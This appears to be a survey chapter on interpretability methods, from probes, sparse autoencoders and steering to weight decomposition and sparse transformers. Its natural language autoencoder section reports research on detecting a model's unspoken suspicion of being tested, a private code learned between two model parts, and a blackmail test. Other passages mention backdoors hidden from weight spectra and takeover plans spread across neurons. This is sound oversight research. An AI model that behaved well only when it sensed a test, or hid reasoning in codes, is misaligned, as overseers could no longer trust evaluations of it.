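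One ambitious plan is to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe. This works only if the model's computation consists entirely of features that such a list can contain. According to *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, weaker versions of this assumption are probably true, but the strong versions probably are not. The DeepMind result doesn't settle the question, because it compares SAEs with probes on a task where the researchers knew what to look for and had labels, the conditions in which probes work best.

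### Causal interventions

Finding information in a network's activations with a probe or an SAE doesn't show that the network uses it. A layer may encode the length of a sentence even if no later layer uses it. To find out whether a component matters, researchers have to change it and run the network again.

Ablation removes a component, usually by setting it to its average value or to zero, as the hook did with h₂ in the six-weight network. In a large network, ablation can mislead because later layers may never normally receive a zero from that component, or because other components compensate for its removal. It also can't distinguish a part specific to one behaviour from a part that every behaviour needs, as Jonas and Kording found with the microprocessor's adders.

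Patching copies a component's value from one run into another. The six-weight network outputs 3 for (1, 2), where h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, and 5 for (2, 1), where h₁ is 2.5 and h₂ is 0. If the examiner runs (1, 2) but replaces h₁ with the 2.5 from the other run, the output becomes 4. Replacing only h₂ also gives 4, so each unit accounts for half of the difference between the two outputs. Because both values come from real runs, patching avoids some of the unnatural states that ablation creates. However, it needs a well-chosen pair of inputs, and it can still combine values that never occur together in a normal run. For example, the input (0, 3) gives an h₂ of 3. If the examiner copies that value into a run on (1, 0), where h₁ is 1, the output becomes −1, which this network never gives for nonnegative inputs.

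Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. In May 2024, Anthropic's researchers amplified an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude began mentioning the bridge in almost every answer. This was good evidence that the feature was related to the bridge.

Successful steering doesn't prove an explanation of what the network normally does. For the input (2, 1), h₂ is zero and contributes nothing to the output, but an examiner can still lower the output from 5 to 0 by setting h₂ to 5.

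Adding a direction may have the expected effect even if its label is wrong. If a model lies more often when an examiner adds a direction labelled "deception", the direction might represent deception, fiction, or playing a villain. In a more demanding test, the examiner would predict an effect that the label doesn't name and compare the result with that of adding a random direction of equal length. The examiner should also check that removing the direction reduces lying in ordinary runs.

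### Descriptions in words

For several years, researchers have had the logit lens, a crude way of turning activations into words. It applies the model's last step, which converts the final layer into a probability for each token, to an earlier layer. Barez and colleagues also cover a Jacobian lens, for decoding what they call "computational dispositions". A Jacobian is a table of how much a slight change in each earlier number would change each later number.

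The logit lens can only produce a ranking of tokens. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, write several short paragraphs about a single activation. An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

- The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one of its input tokens and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
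- The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the explanation and produces a list of numbers that should match the original activation.

The researchers first train both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. After that, they train without reference explanations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent to get closer to the original activation. Gradients can't pass through the verbaliser's choice of words, so the researchers train it with reinforcement learning, rewarding explanations that lead to a close reconstruction.

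The fraction of variance explained measures the quality of the reconstruction. It is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error of always guessing the average activation, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and guessing the average scores 0. The summaries alone scored 0.3 to 0.4. The finished NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their reconstructions miss 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations.

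This objective doesn't require the explanations to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the text turned into gibberish while the score went up, because the two parts had learned a private code. To check the finished NLAs for such a code, the researchers paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

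On tests with known answers, the explanations became more informative during training, although some gains were small. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%. Its writing got worse as training went on, and it made false statements at a substantial rate throughout.

#### Invented details

For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA's explanation included the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text did not mention. This kind of error was typical, as claims about a text's theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. The researchers also deleted claims one at a time to see how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the results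 were too noisy to show whether any one claim was true.

All of these checks concern claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. A claim that the model "suspects a test" can't be checked this way, so the researchers use explanations to generate hypotheses, which they then test by other methods.

This method worked well on a fault in early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the explanations of the model's activations referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. They suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they then found such examples in the training data.

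In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose true answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. A separate analysis of SAE features supported this, since an "ends in 91" feature was active while the model read the question. The NLA's explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers interpreted this as the model registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive.

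#### Steering with edited explanations

An examiner can also rewrite an explanation, have the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steer the model with the difference. The researchers did this while Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The explanation of the activations at the end of that line mentioned a coming rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". With strong enough steering, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the completions were strange.

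The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering might have made that word more likely without changing any plan. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did without steering or with steering in a random direction. Since the edit did not add a request for an odd number, this is better evidence that the explanation had captured how the model represented the reward. However, the setting was artificial, and the model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle.

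#### Unspoken suspicion of a test

The most important use so far concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the test is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they could also represent the suspicion without writing it down.

The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, generated an explanation for each token, and had another model check whether any of the explanations mentioned an evaluation. With 50 explanations per response, a checker that wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand would flag about 5% of responses, so they needed ordinary conversations for comparison. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of people at Anthropic using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and both were conversations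 about designing evaluations.

The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Making prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. For example, one rewrite turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from somebody with an unidentified compound. Steering the model towards or away from representations of testing also changed the rate as the researchers had predicted.

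These manipulations partly address the problem of missing labels that DeepMind's researchers described for deception. Researchers cannot observe what the model believes, but they can change how much a prompt looks like a test and see whether the reading changes with it. The readings are useful for comparing evaluations, but they are not probabilities, and the method can miss suspicion that the model states in writing. In a test where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it was suspicious in more responses than the NLA flagged, because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

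The choice of layer also affects the results. For the model with the chocolate recipes, an NLA on a layer just before the middle produced terms related to bias in the reward model, but an NLA two thirds of the way through did not. An examiner using only the later layer would have seen the individual habits but not the idea that connected them.

### Are the neurons readable after all?

Researchers build SAEs because they think a network's neurons are too tangled to study directly. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, disputes this. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped make superposition the standard explanation for this tangling. He now thinks the field misread its main examples, though he calls his new view a working hypothesis.

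Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an image model that fires on both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he now says it detects pointed V-shapes, since it also fires on flames and foxes' faces, while rounded shapes lower its activation. He thinks much of what looks like arbitrary mixing comes from "recursive generalization", where a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then expands to neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

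He also retrained the image model with ordinary architectural improvements, but kept its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original were easy to interpret, but by his count 99% to 100% were in the new version.

For language models, his figures are for neuron "poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, because each may have its own meaning. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

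thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures measure different things. For the older figure, from 2023, GPT-4 wrote short explanations of 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, and only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activations. The newer figure is based on judging whether a neuron has one main job, in a much more recent model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The model is the same, but the standard is still looser than the 2023 one.

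How much looser depends on what counts as one meaning. Cammarata says that the percentage changes with the treatment of weak activations and with "what you view as 'one thing'". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that the essay's definition is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and Zha, 2026) used AI agents to divide each neuron's activations into groups with separate meanings and refine the explanations by checking them against the neuron's behaviour. The resulting explanations matched the activations better than those from a single attempt, and they included meanings that the simpler method had missed. This supports Cammarata's view that better tools make neurons easier to describe, but not his view that most neurons have only one meaning.

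#### From labels to predictions

Whether a description predicts what a neuron does is easier to test than whether the neuron has one meaning. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published Goodfire's technical results on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and another model then used the descriptions in three tests:

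- It judged whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. This recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.
- It wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These are stronger tests than asking whether a description sounds right, because a wrong description would usually fail them. The 95% figure is the least impressive of the three, since random text is easy to rule out. To tell whether a neuron detects Colorado in particular, a tester would also have to try passages about Utah.

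The descriptions also work best for strong activations. To justify focusing on these, Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations for each token, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. But the loss is an average over ordinary text, so a small rise could hide a large effect on a few rare inputs, and harmful behaviour may depend on such inputs.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the first post by a group called inneratom-ai on the forum LessWrong, repeated the measurement on 23 open models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's percentage had also left out an expert that is always switched on. Including that expert raises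 the share of active neurons that Goodfire's rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%.

Larger models use a smaller share of their neurons on each token but have more neurons to examine. The group has not tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main function. Cammarata expects explanations to constrain one another as more of a network is explained, so understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding selected parts. Nobody has yet shown this for a large language model.

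testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes Goodfire's work but returns to the original purpose of this research, which was partly to anticipate problems that nobody has yet seen. A description based on the texts that activate a neuron covers only the kinds of text that researchers have tried.

Nanda told journalists that the findings were "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He worries that researchers may partly understand each neuron and still be unable to guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects looks harmless, he said, but it could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Checking combinations is much harder than checking individual neurons, because the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token form about 41 billion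 pairs.

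## Reading the parameters without running the network

Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions all require running the model on some input, and what researchers learn this way may not hold for inputs they did not try. The parameters are the same for every input, so researchers who could read the computation directly from them would learn something about untried inputs, which tests of the model's outputs cannot provide.

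A single weight usually means nothing by itself. An engineer could rotate a language model's residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and nearly every number in those matrices would change, but the model would behave as before. Researchers therefore look for meaningful combinations of weights.

### Multiplying weights along a path

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied very small transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. Theirs had one or two attention layers and no other kind of layer. In such a model, information from a token that a head attends to passes through four matrices:

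- The embedding E turns the token into a list of numbers.
- The head's value matrix V reduces that list to a shorter one.
- The head's output matrix O writes the result into the residual stream of the present token.
- The unembedding U turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token.

With the attention shares held fixed, a one-layer model only multiplies and adds, so the researchers could expand it like brackets in algebra:

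scores = U·E·(present token) + share × U·O·V·E·(attended token) + …

The first term handles pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". The second kind of term occurs once for each head and each token that head attends to. The product U·O·V·E is a table that shows how attending to any token affects the score of any next token. A similar product of the head's query and key matrices gives the attention score for every pair of tokens.

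Take an invented model with only two tokens, A and B. E turns A into (1, 1) and B into (1, −1). V keeps only the second number, so A has the value 1 and B has −1. O multiplies the value by (0, 2). U scores A as the sum of the two numbers in the residual stream and B as the first minus the second. Multiplying all four gives this table:

| | Change in A's score | Change in B's score |
|---|---|---|
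| Head attends to A | +2 | −2 |
| Head attends to B | −2 | +2 |

The diagonal entries are positive and larger than the others in their rows, so the head makes whichever token it attends to more likely to come next, which is called copying. The comparison within the row matters because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Suppose the query-key table gives B a score of 3 for attending to A and 0 for attending to itself. After the text "A B", the head puts about 95% of its attention on A, which adds about 1.8 to A's output score and subtracts the same amount from B's.

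A real vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues summarized the tables using their eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own score. In the example, the table multiplies "A minus B" by 4 and "A plus B" by 0, so its eigenvalues are 4 and 0. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mainly copying.

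Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof. If attending to A changed the scores of A and B by +4 and −2, and attending to B changed them by +3 and −1, the eigenvalues would be 1 and 2, but the head would favour A even when it attended to B.

The tables also revealed the cause of a mistake that would look arbitrary from outside the network. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". One table determines whether "in" or "at" attends to "keep", and the other determines which words become more likely as a result, so the head can't match "mind" to "in" alone.

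In a two-layer model, researchers can also multiply the matrices of a later head by those of an earlier one. If the earlier head writes in directions that the later head doesn't read, the product is close to zero. In one model, Elhage and colleagues found that only one first-layer head had much influence on the second layer, where it fed several "induction heads". An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

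The researchers could tell from the weights which heads were connected, but they also ran the model to see what the heads did. They looked at the model's attention on the opening of a Harry Potter book and then on random tokens repeated three times. The heads still found the repetitions in the random tokens, where ordinary word statistics were no help.

### Nonlinear layers and shared directions

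This method doesn't extend to whole language models, because about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters are in its MLP layers, whose neurons apply a nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero.

For example, in the six-weight network, multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products for each input gives 2×1 + (−1)×(−1) = 3 for x₁ and 2×0.5 + (−1)×1 = 0 for x₂. This suggests that the output is three times x₁ and that x₂ doesn't matter. This formula gives the correct output, 3, for the input (1, 2). For (2, 1), it gives 6, but the network outputs 5 because h₂ is off. The formula is correct only when both hidden units are on, and an examiner has to know the input to tell whether both are on.

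Superposition also makes it hard to tell from the weights which connections matter. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers so far contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so their output directions have to overlap. Suppose one feature has the direction (1, 0) and another has (0.6, 0.8). A later neuron that reads (1, 0) also picks up 0.6 of the second feature, which looks like a connection between that feature and the neuron. This overlap might affect the output often or almost never, depending on how often the second feature occurs in texts where the neuron matters, and the weights don't contain that information.

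### Weight spectra

Other researchers summarise a weight matrix without interpreting its parts. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into rank-one pieces. Each piece reads one direction and writes one direction, with a strength given by its singular value. The copying table above has singular values of 4 and 0, so it has only one active piece, which reads the difference between A and B and writes the same difference back.

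Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney's tool WeightWatcher examines the full set of singular values, or spectrum, of a layer's weight matrix. The squared singular values of a large random matrix have a fairly sharp upper limit, while those of a trained layer usually have a long tail of large values. WeightWatcher fits a power law to this tail, in which the density of squared values λ falls in proportion to λ^(−α). If α is 2, values ten times as large are 100 times as rare, and if α is 4, they are 10,000 times as rare. By the tool's rule of thumb, a well-trained layer has an α between 2 and 6.

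In 2021, Martin, Mahoney and Serena Peng compared such measures across hundreds of published models. The power-law measures tracked reported accuracy within families of similar models, and they separated well-trained models from poorly trained ones better than measures of the overall size of the weights did. This makes them useful to someone who downloads a model but has no test data. Martin and Mahoney also analysed models from a contest on predicting accuracy. They found that the shape of the tail predicted accuracy well among networks of equal depth but could fail when they pooled networks of different depths.

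Even where α works as an indicator of how well a layer has trained, it doesn't show what the layer has learned. For example, a backdoor that occupies one direction out of several thousand may barely change α.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition also breaks matrices into simple pieces, but it chooses the pieces by their effect on the model's output. Goodfire argues that reading activations doesn't explain the computations that produced them. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) similarly argues that if gradient descent encodes mechanisms in the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

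One group of researchers has developed three versions:

| Method | What counts as a part | How it decides which parts an input needs | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based (APD), January 2025 | A list as long as the network's whole set of parameters | Keeps the parts with the largest estimated effect | Toy models |
| Stochastic (SPD), June 2025 | A rank-one piece of one weight matrix | Trains a second network to predict it, and checks by removing parts at random | Mostly toy models; others tried one layer of GPT-2 small |
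| Adversarial (VPD), April 2026 | A rank-one piece of one weight matrix | Also searches for the most damaging removals | A language model with 67 million parameters |

In all three, the parts should add up to the original weights, and the model should need as few of them as possible for any one input. APD uses a lot of memory because each part is as large as the network, which is one reason *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) switched to rank-one parts. A separate method, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, looks for directions that rebuild each example's gradient rather than the weights.

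Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced VPD. They call the rank-one pieces subcomponents, and a matrix may have more of them than it has rows or columns. For each token, the second network gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1. VPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a number between its g and 1, so it can weaken or remove the unimportant ones but must keep the important ones. Training minimises a weighted sum of five quantities:

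1. The change in the model's output when VPD draws these multipliers at random.
2. The change in output when a gradient-based search chooses the multipliers to do the most damage.
3. The total importance of all subcomponents, so that few count as necessary.
4. A penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens for which a subcomponent is important.
5. The difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.

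The fourth quantity discourages combining unrelated jobs in one subcomponent. Ignoring a constant, the penalty for a subcomponent that is fully important on 100 tokens is 100 × log₂(101), or about 666. The total penalty for two subcomponents that each handle 50 of those tokens is about 567, so training favours the split.

The first two require every combination of unimportant parts to be removable, which is stricter than requiring that they can all be removed at once. If one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5. VPD therefore has to treat both as important.

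Without this requirement, a decomposition could reproduce every output without explaining anything, by having a separate part for each training example and switching on only that part. When VPD was given eight times as many subcomponents, the number it used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

#### Results on a small language model

The 67-million-parameter model has four layers and appears to be the largest language model anyone has decomposed as a whole in this way. Kimi K2 is about 15,000 times as large. In the main run, VPD found about 10,000 active subcomponents, and on average 205 of them were important for any one token.

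Running the model with only the important subcomponents raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the omitted subcomponents contribute a good deal. With the same number of active parts, VPD kept more of the model's performance than transcoders, which imitate layers with sparse features. But this advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained all the methods towards the same objective.

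One attention head attends mostly to the previous token, and many others attend to it to some extent. VPD traced this behaviour to a pair of subcomponents, one for queries and one for keys, that span several heads. Studies of single heads would miss this. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most others had little effect.

The researchers also edited the model by hand so that it would complete a colon as a surprised face. They picked a subcomponent that responds to the start of an emoticon and replaced the direction it writes with the one for "o". The edit worked, but fine-tuning a small add-on to the same matrix with 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. They had also chosen an easy case. The result is therefore stronger evidence that they understood this subcomponent than it is that hand-editing is a good way to change a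 model.

A larger weakness is that some combinations of the parts VPD labels unimportant matter a great deal. The search for damaging removals can alter only those parts, yet the altered model's predictions had a KL divergence from the original's of 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320, where 0 means identical. Complete robustness may be too strict a standard, since the search can exploit tiny effects that never combine in normal use, but the researchers don't know how much robustness is enough.

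### Networks with mostly zero weights

VPD is meant to untangle an ordinary model after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to be less tangled from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

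The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it when every other component was frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, "dense" models with the same loss on general code.

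The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

The researchers used another circuit to predict a failure. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, a model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the average is above a threshold. If the threshold were 0.15, two open brackets in 10 tokens (an average of 0.2) would exceed it and one (0.1) would not, but two in 40 tokens (0.05) would also fall below it. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with one bracket too few, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This was a harder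 test than rebuilding known outputs because the prediction was about the full model on inputs outside the original task.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a given number of parameters, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones.

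They also tried to interpret a dense model by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to produce the other type. A similar test on colons had a weaker effect.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this is not true of dense models. Sparse training therefore seems to make weights interpretable, rather than reveal that they already were.

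### Which findings needed no input data

Much of this research studies parameters but still relies on running the model:

| Work | Obtained from parameters alone | Relied on inputs or activations |
|---|---|---|
| Small attention-only models | Token tables, eigenvalues, and which heads feed which | Observing what induction heads do |
| WeightWatcher | The exponent α | Test scores, to establish what α predicts |
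| VPD | How strongly two known subcomponents can interact | Finding the subcomponents, their importance and their labels |
| Weight-sparse models | Which components connect, and how strongly | Finding circuits for a task and naming their components |

VPD's "static" measure of interaction still uses one statistic from data, the sign of each subcomponent's average activation, because the weights alone don't show whether an interaction usually raises or lowers attention.

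Gao and colleagues hope to trace sparse circuits without task data. This looks feasible for the quotation mark circuit, since its four main components have only 41 connections, nine of which the circuit uses. The researchers think it would be difficult for the bracket circuit, whose components have 283 connections, with another 1,217 in components they left out of their description.

### The case for complete reverse engineering

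Barez and colleagues trace the idea of extracting a whole mechanism to the 1990s, when researchers converted recurrent networks into finite-state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. Elhage and colleagues compared their aim to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, the task Byrnes used as his example of a black box. They hoped this work would explain known safety problems and perhaps anticipate problems in future models.

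Bushnaq and colleagues describe how researchers might build up a description of the whole model. If one set of subcomponents explains the model's output on one text and another set explains its output on a second text, the two sets together should still reproduce both outputs. Researchers could combine explanations this way, first for narrow behaviours such as closing brackets and then for broader ones. The full description would include behaviour that nobody had thought to test, although it would not by itself guarantee anything about the outputs. The researchers say it is unclear whether their current decomposition is robust enough for this.

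The usual objection is that these methods do not scale. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that by 2024 and 2025, methods that had worked on artificially simple models were failing on real ones. Labour is part of the problem, since Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of three circuits, and at that rate a million circuits would take 4,000 working years. AI agents already describe neurons and could do much of this work too.

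Automation wouldn't make the resulting description shorter. Elhage and colleagues said they understood their one-layer model the way someone understands a large database. They fully understood how it worked, but it held far too much for anyone to keep in mind. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

A description of a model's parameters could be useful even if nobody can read all of it, because an examiner could search it like a database. For example, they might search for the parts that can make the model send a password to a stranger. But finding none would be weak evidence that none exist if the description left out parts that matter, as VPD's currently does.

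Gao and colleagues also suggest a less ambitious approach, training a sparse model with bridges on texts about a single subject, such as deception or refusal. This would take far less compute, but somebody would have to choose the texts, so the findings would again depend on which inputs people had thought to try.

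## Telling parameter changes from structural changes

Developers usually keep training a model after researchers have described it, so the description may not fit later checkpoints. Comparing the parameters of two checkpoints shows how much the values changed, but not whether the model now does something different or does the same thing in a different way. A change to a network can affect its parameter values, its architecture, its learned structure (features and circuits) and its input-output behaviour, meaning what it computes for every possible input.

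A network's architecture and parameter values together determine its learned structure and behaviour, so the learned structure or behaviour can change only if the architecture or parameter values change. Otherwise, nearly any combination of changes is possible, even in very small networks.

### Four small changes

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces a negative total with zero. The network f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x) has one hidden unit, with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. It outputs 6x for positive x and 0 otherwise. Changing the weights to 4 and 1.5 leaves the output the same for every x, even though it moves the weights a distance of √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5, which is large compared with their original norm of about 3.6.

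An engineer could also split the unit into two copies, each with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1.5. The architecture now has two hidden units, but the function is still 3·ReLU(2x). The split does change the results of ablation. Removing the only unit of the original sets every output to zero, while removing one of the copies halves the outputs.

A small change to a network's parameters can have a large effect on its outputs. In f(x) = 0.1·ReLU(2x), changing the outgoing weight from 0.1 to −0.1 moves the parameters by only 0.2 but reverses the sign of every nonzero output.

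A network's learned structure can change while its function stays the same. For example, the network y = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x) + c·x has two hidden units and a direct connection from input to output. With (a, b, c) = (1, 1, 0), it computes the absolute value of x by handling positive and negative inputs separately. With (2, 0, −1), it computes the same function by doubling ReLU(x) and subtracting x. Removing the second hidden unit makes the first version output zero for all negative inputs but has no effect on the second version.

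| Change | Distance moved | Architecture | Learned structure | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (2, 3) become (4, 1.5) | 2.5 | Same | Same | Same |
| One unit becomes two copies | Not defined, as the lists differ in length | Different | Duplicated | Same |
| Outgoing weight 0.1 becomes −0.1 | 0.2 | Same | Same unit, opposite effect | Reversed |
| Absolute value by another route | 1.7 | Same | Different | Same |

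### Symmetries

The move from (2, 3) to (4, 1.5) is a symmetry, a change to the parameters that preserves every output. ReLU(c·z) equals c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c doesn't change the network's output. Many language models use smoother activation functions, for which this isn't exactly true. But doubling the query weights of a standard attention head and halving its key weights leaves its attention scores unchanged.

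Hidden units also have no natural order. A layer with 1,000 units has 1,000! possible orderings (a number with 2,568 digits), and every ordering computes the same function as long as each unit keeps its own connections. Swapping the two units of the earlier six-weight network moves its weights a distance of about 5.1. The original weights have a norm of only about 2.9, so by this measure the swapped network is farther from the original than a network with all six weights set to zero.

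Gradient descent takes small steps, so fine-tuning rarely reorders a model's units, and researchers can reasonably compare unit 500 before fine-tuning with unit 500 after. Two models trained from different random starts have no shared unit order, so researchers have to match up their units before they can meaningfully compare weights.

Networks that compute the same function may respond differently to further training. Suppose x is 1 and the error grows by 1 for each unit of output. The gradient is (3, 2) for the weights (2, 3) and (1.5, 4) for the weights (4, 1.5). A small gradient step changes the output in proportion to the sum of the squares of these gradient values, which is 13 for the first network and 18.25 for the second. With the same learning rate, the second network's output moves about 40% further.

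### Growing and pruning a network

The architecture usually stays fixed during training, but engineers sometimes change it partway through. *Net2Net* (Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens, 2015) describes two ways to enlarge a network without changing the function it computes. One widens a layer by copying units and dividing their outgoing weights among the copies, as in the split above. The other deepens the network by inserting a layer that initially passes its input through unchanged. The larger network starts with everything the smaller one had learned, and further training uses the extra capacity.

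Exact copies would waste the added capacity, because two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights get identical gradients and so stay identical after every step. Engineers therefore add a little noise to make them differ. The expansion changes the architecture without changing the behaviour, and any new learned structure develops later, if at all.

Pruning removes connections or units from a network. In 2015, Song Han and colleagues cut an image classifier from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy, by removing small weights and retraining the rest. But a pruned network can match the original's accuracy without computing the same function. Sara Hooker and colleagues later found that pruned image classifiers with almost the same overall accuracy as the originals did disproportionately badly on a small subset of images.

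Whether a unit is safe to remove depends on the learned structure. The absolute-value network produces the same outputs with weights (2, 0, −1) as with (1, 1, 0). Deleting the second unit changes no outputs in the first case but breaks the network for half of all inputs in the second.

Some methods keep changing the connections throughout training. RigL, a 2020 method, periodically removes the connections with the smallest weights and adds absent ones with the largest gradients. The sparse training by Gao and colleagues has a similar effect, since a weight that is zero after one step can become nonzero after a later one. For these methods, the line between architecture and learned structure is partly a matter of definition. It seems most useful to count the rule, such as "one weight in 1,000 may be nonzero", as architecture and the particular connections that survive as learned structure.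 A mixture-of-experts model doesn't change its architecture when it sends different tokens through different experts.

### Straight lines between networks

Researchers can compare two networks of the same architecture by testing the networks that lie between them. If θ_A and θ_B are their lists of parameters, each point on the straight line between them is a network too:

θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ_A + α·θ_B, with α from 0 to 1

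The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds a straight-line average of the losses at the two ends:

barrier = max over α of [ L(θ(α)) − (1 − α)·L(θ_A) − α·L(θ_B) ]

If the barrier is about zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected. In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues copied an image classifier at different points in training, trained the copies on the same data in different orders, and measured the barrier between the results. Copies made at the very start often ended up with a barrier between them, while copies made slightly later did not. So these networks settled early in training into a region that later randomness didn't move them out of.

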